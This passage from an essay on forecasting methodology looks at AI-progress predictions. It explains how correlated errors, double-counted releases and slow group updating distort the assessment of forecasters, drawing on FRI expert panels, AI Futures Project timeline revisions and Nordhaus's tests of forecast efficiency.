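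A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by writing down in advance how large the miss should be on a later date under each explanation. If the doubling time is now 137 days, the gap from the old forecast grows by 0.9 doublings a year. If the results reflect a temporary lift that halves every six months, a quarter of the original gap remains after a year. Three models released in the same month add little to this comparison because their results show the gap at almost the same date.

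### Many forecasts scored on the same releases

Forecasters' records contain the same kind of dependence. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasters in an earlier study by the same institute had also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

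In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The expert median implied a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's long-run trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, during the survey, METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That single release accounted for nearly all the growth the median expert had expected by December.

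These five misses count less against the panel than five independent ones would. If progress speeds up, a panel that expects it to continue at its long-run pace will be too low on almost every benchmark question, because the same models set the records on most of them. The individual scores are noisy too. A reader commenting under the institute's report noted that GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems out of 15, which gives a 95% interval of 12% to 62%. The misses are still good evidence that the panel's shared assumption about the pace was too slow, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its members would misjudge a question that depends on something else.

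If the errors on k questions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent errors. With ρ = 0.5, 20 questions are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of questions is worth more than two. To test a forecaster further, we need questions that resolve on different models, in different years or on different kinds of evidence.

How an analyst groups the questions can change the conclusion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with AI 2027, a detailed scenario that they helped write. When they averaged over categories of predictions, progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They consider the separate count the worse indicator.

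Agreement between methods raises the same problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will be able to replace a leading company's human software engineers, using three methods based on METR's time horizons, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three gave about the same date and took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results first, which makes the agreement stronger evidence. But all three methods track the same models over the same months, and one person chose the inputs for each. The authors also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. If the methods' errors correlate at 0.5, the three together provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent methods.

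One release can also count twice in a forecast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reason was that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. To the extent that his impression of Opus 4.6 came from the skills that METR's tasks measure, the two reasons count the same evidence twice.

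In November 2026, a single investigation, METR's assessment of Anthropic, had a still larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expect that an AI system will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Most of their extrapolations point to 2027, and one points to mid-2028. Most of these extrapolations rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so a mistake in the data from this one company could affect them together.

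An estimate this surprising should dominate a forecast only if it is also reliable. If a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a prior probability of 4%, evidence ten times as probable under such a speed-up would raise it to 29%. Raising it to 50% would require evidence 24 times as probable. One of the team's methods treats the estimate as certain by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up is 1.7 in November. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because growth between May and November was then slower than in most of the futures that matched November alone.

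Evidence from a different source is more useful here than another extrapolation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's AI systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company are not decisive either, but they are not based on the tasks in METR's suite.

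### Errors and revisions

A series of forecasts can have dependent errors even when the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Suppose that every month someone forecasts the ECI 12 months ahead, and the index follows a random walk with drift. Two forecasts made a month apart share 11 of the 12 monthly shocks that cause their errors, so the errors have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92. A single surprising release can make a whole year of forecasts too low. Only forecasts made at least 12 months apart are separate tests.

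Revisions provide a better test because they should not depend on one another. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, considers successive forecasts of the same event. If each forecast uses all the information available at the time, a revision can only reflect news, and nobody can predict news from earlier revisions. A forecaster who expects to raise their estimate next month should raise it now. Let Fₜ be the forecast at time t. The test fits

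Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ = α + β(Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₂) + uₜ

where u is the part of a revision that the previous one doesn't predict. An efficient forecaster has α and β equal to zero. A positive β means that they react too little at first and then revise again in the same direction, while a negative β means that they overreact and then reverse part of the change.

Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated with earlier ones. Many of the revisions probably reflect the same events, so the tests are not independent, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance. It suggests that forecasters usually reacted too little to news.

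In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks that many of AI forecasters' updates in November 2026 made up for earlier failures to update. He notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 already included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. If that estimate was credible, part of the November revision was predictable. But forecasters may have had good reason to discount a company's figures about itself until METR had examined the underlying data.

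The AI Futures Project publishes the updates by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues, which form a short record that can be tested. In May 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported that Lifland had changed two models of when AI will surpass the best human programmers in response to feedback. One median moved from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. His overall forecast for a slightly easier milestone also moved later, from 2030 in April 2025 to early 2032 by the start of 2026. He then moved it to mid-2030 in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. In November he moved his median for automated research from about 2030 to 2027.

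Lifland therefore moved the dates later twice and then earlier three times. If each revision were independent and equally likely to go either way, five revisions would change direction at most once 31% of the time, so this pattern is not evidence of underreaction. The milestones also changed along the way. The revisions do show that this group did not simply move its dates earlier with each new model.

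Median arrival dates can also move later in a predictable way, even when the forecaster is perfectly efficient. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median date is always 6.6 years away, so each year without the event moves it a year later. The small chance that the event happens balances these delays. Nordhaus's test therefore works better on a forecast of a quantity, such as the ECI score at the end of 2027, than on a median arrival date.

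Successive changes in a large group's median forecast can also be correlated because members update at different times. On Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and update them when they choose, some of the forecasts behind a community median are always out of date. Suppose that a random fifth of a group's members respond to the news each month. The group's average then moves by 20% of the full response in the first month, 16% in the second and 13% in the third, so successive revisions have a correlation of 0.8, even if every member responds correctly when they update. Metaculus reduces this delay by giving recent forecasts more weight, but a steady drift in its median may still reflect slow updating by the group, and a reader who knows the news can partly anticipate the drift.

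Surveying the same people again avoids some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then asked them again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But individual changes varied, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one. Two surveys give only one revision per person, though, and the test needs at least two.

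Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling forecasts of different events when there are only a few for each. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. Pooling would help less for AI than one would expect from the number of forecasts, because a strong new model can change forecasts of time horizons, benchmark scores and automated research on the same day. The pooled test would then count one surprise several times.
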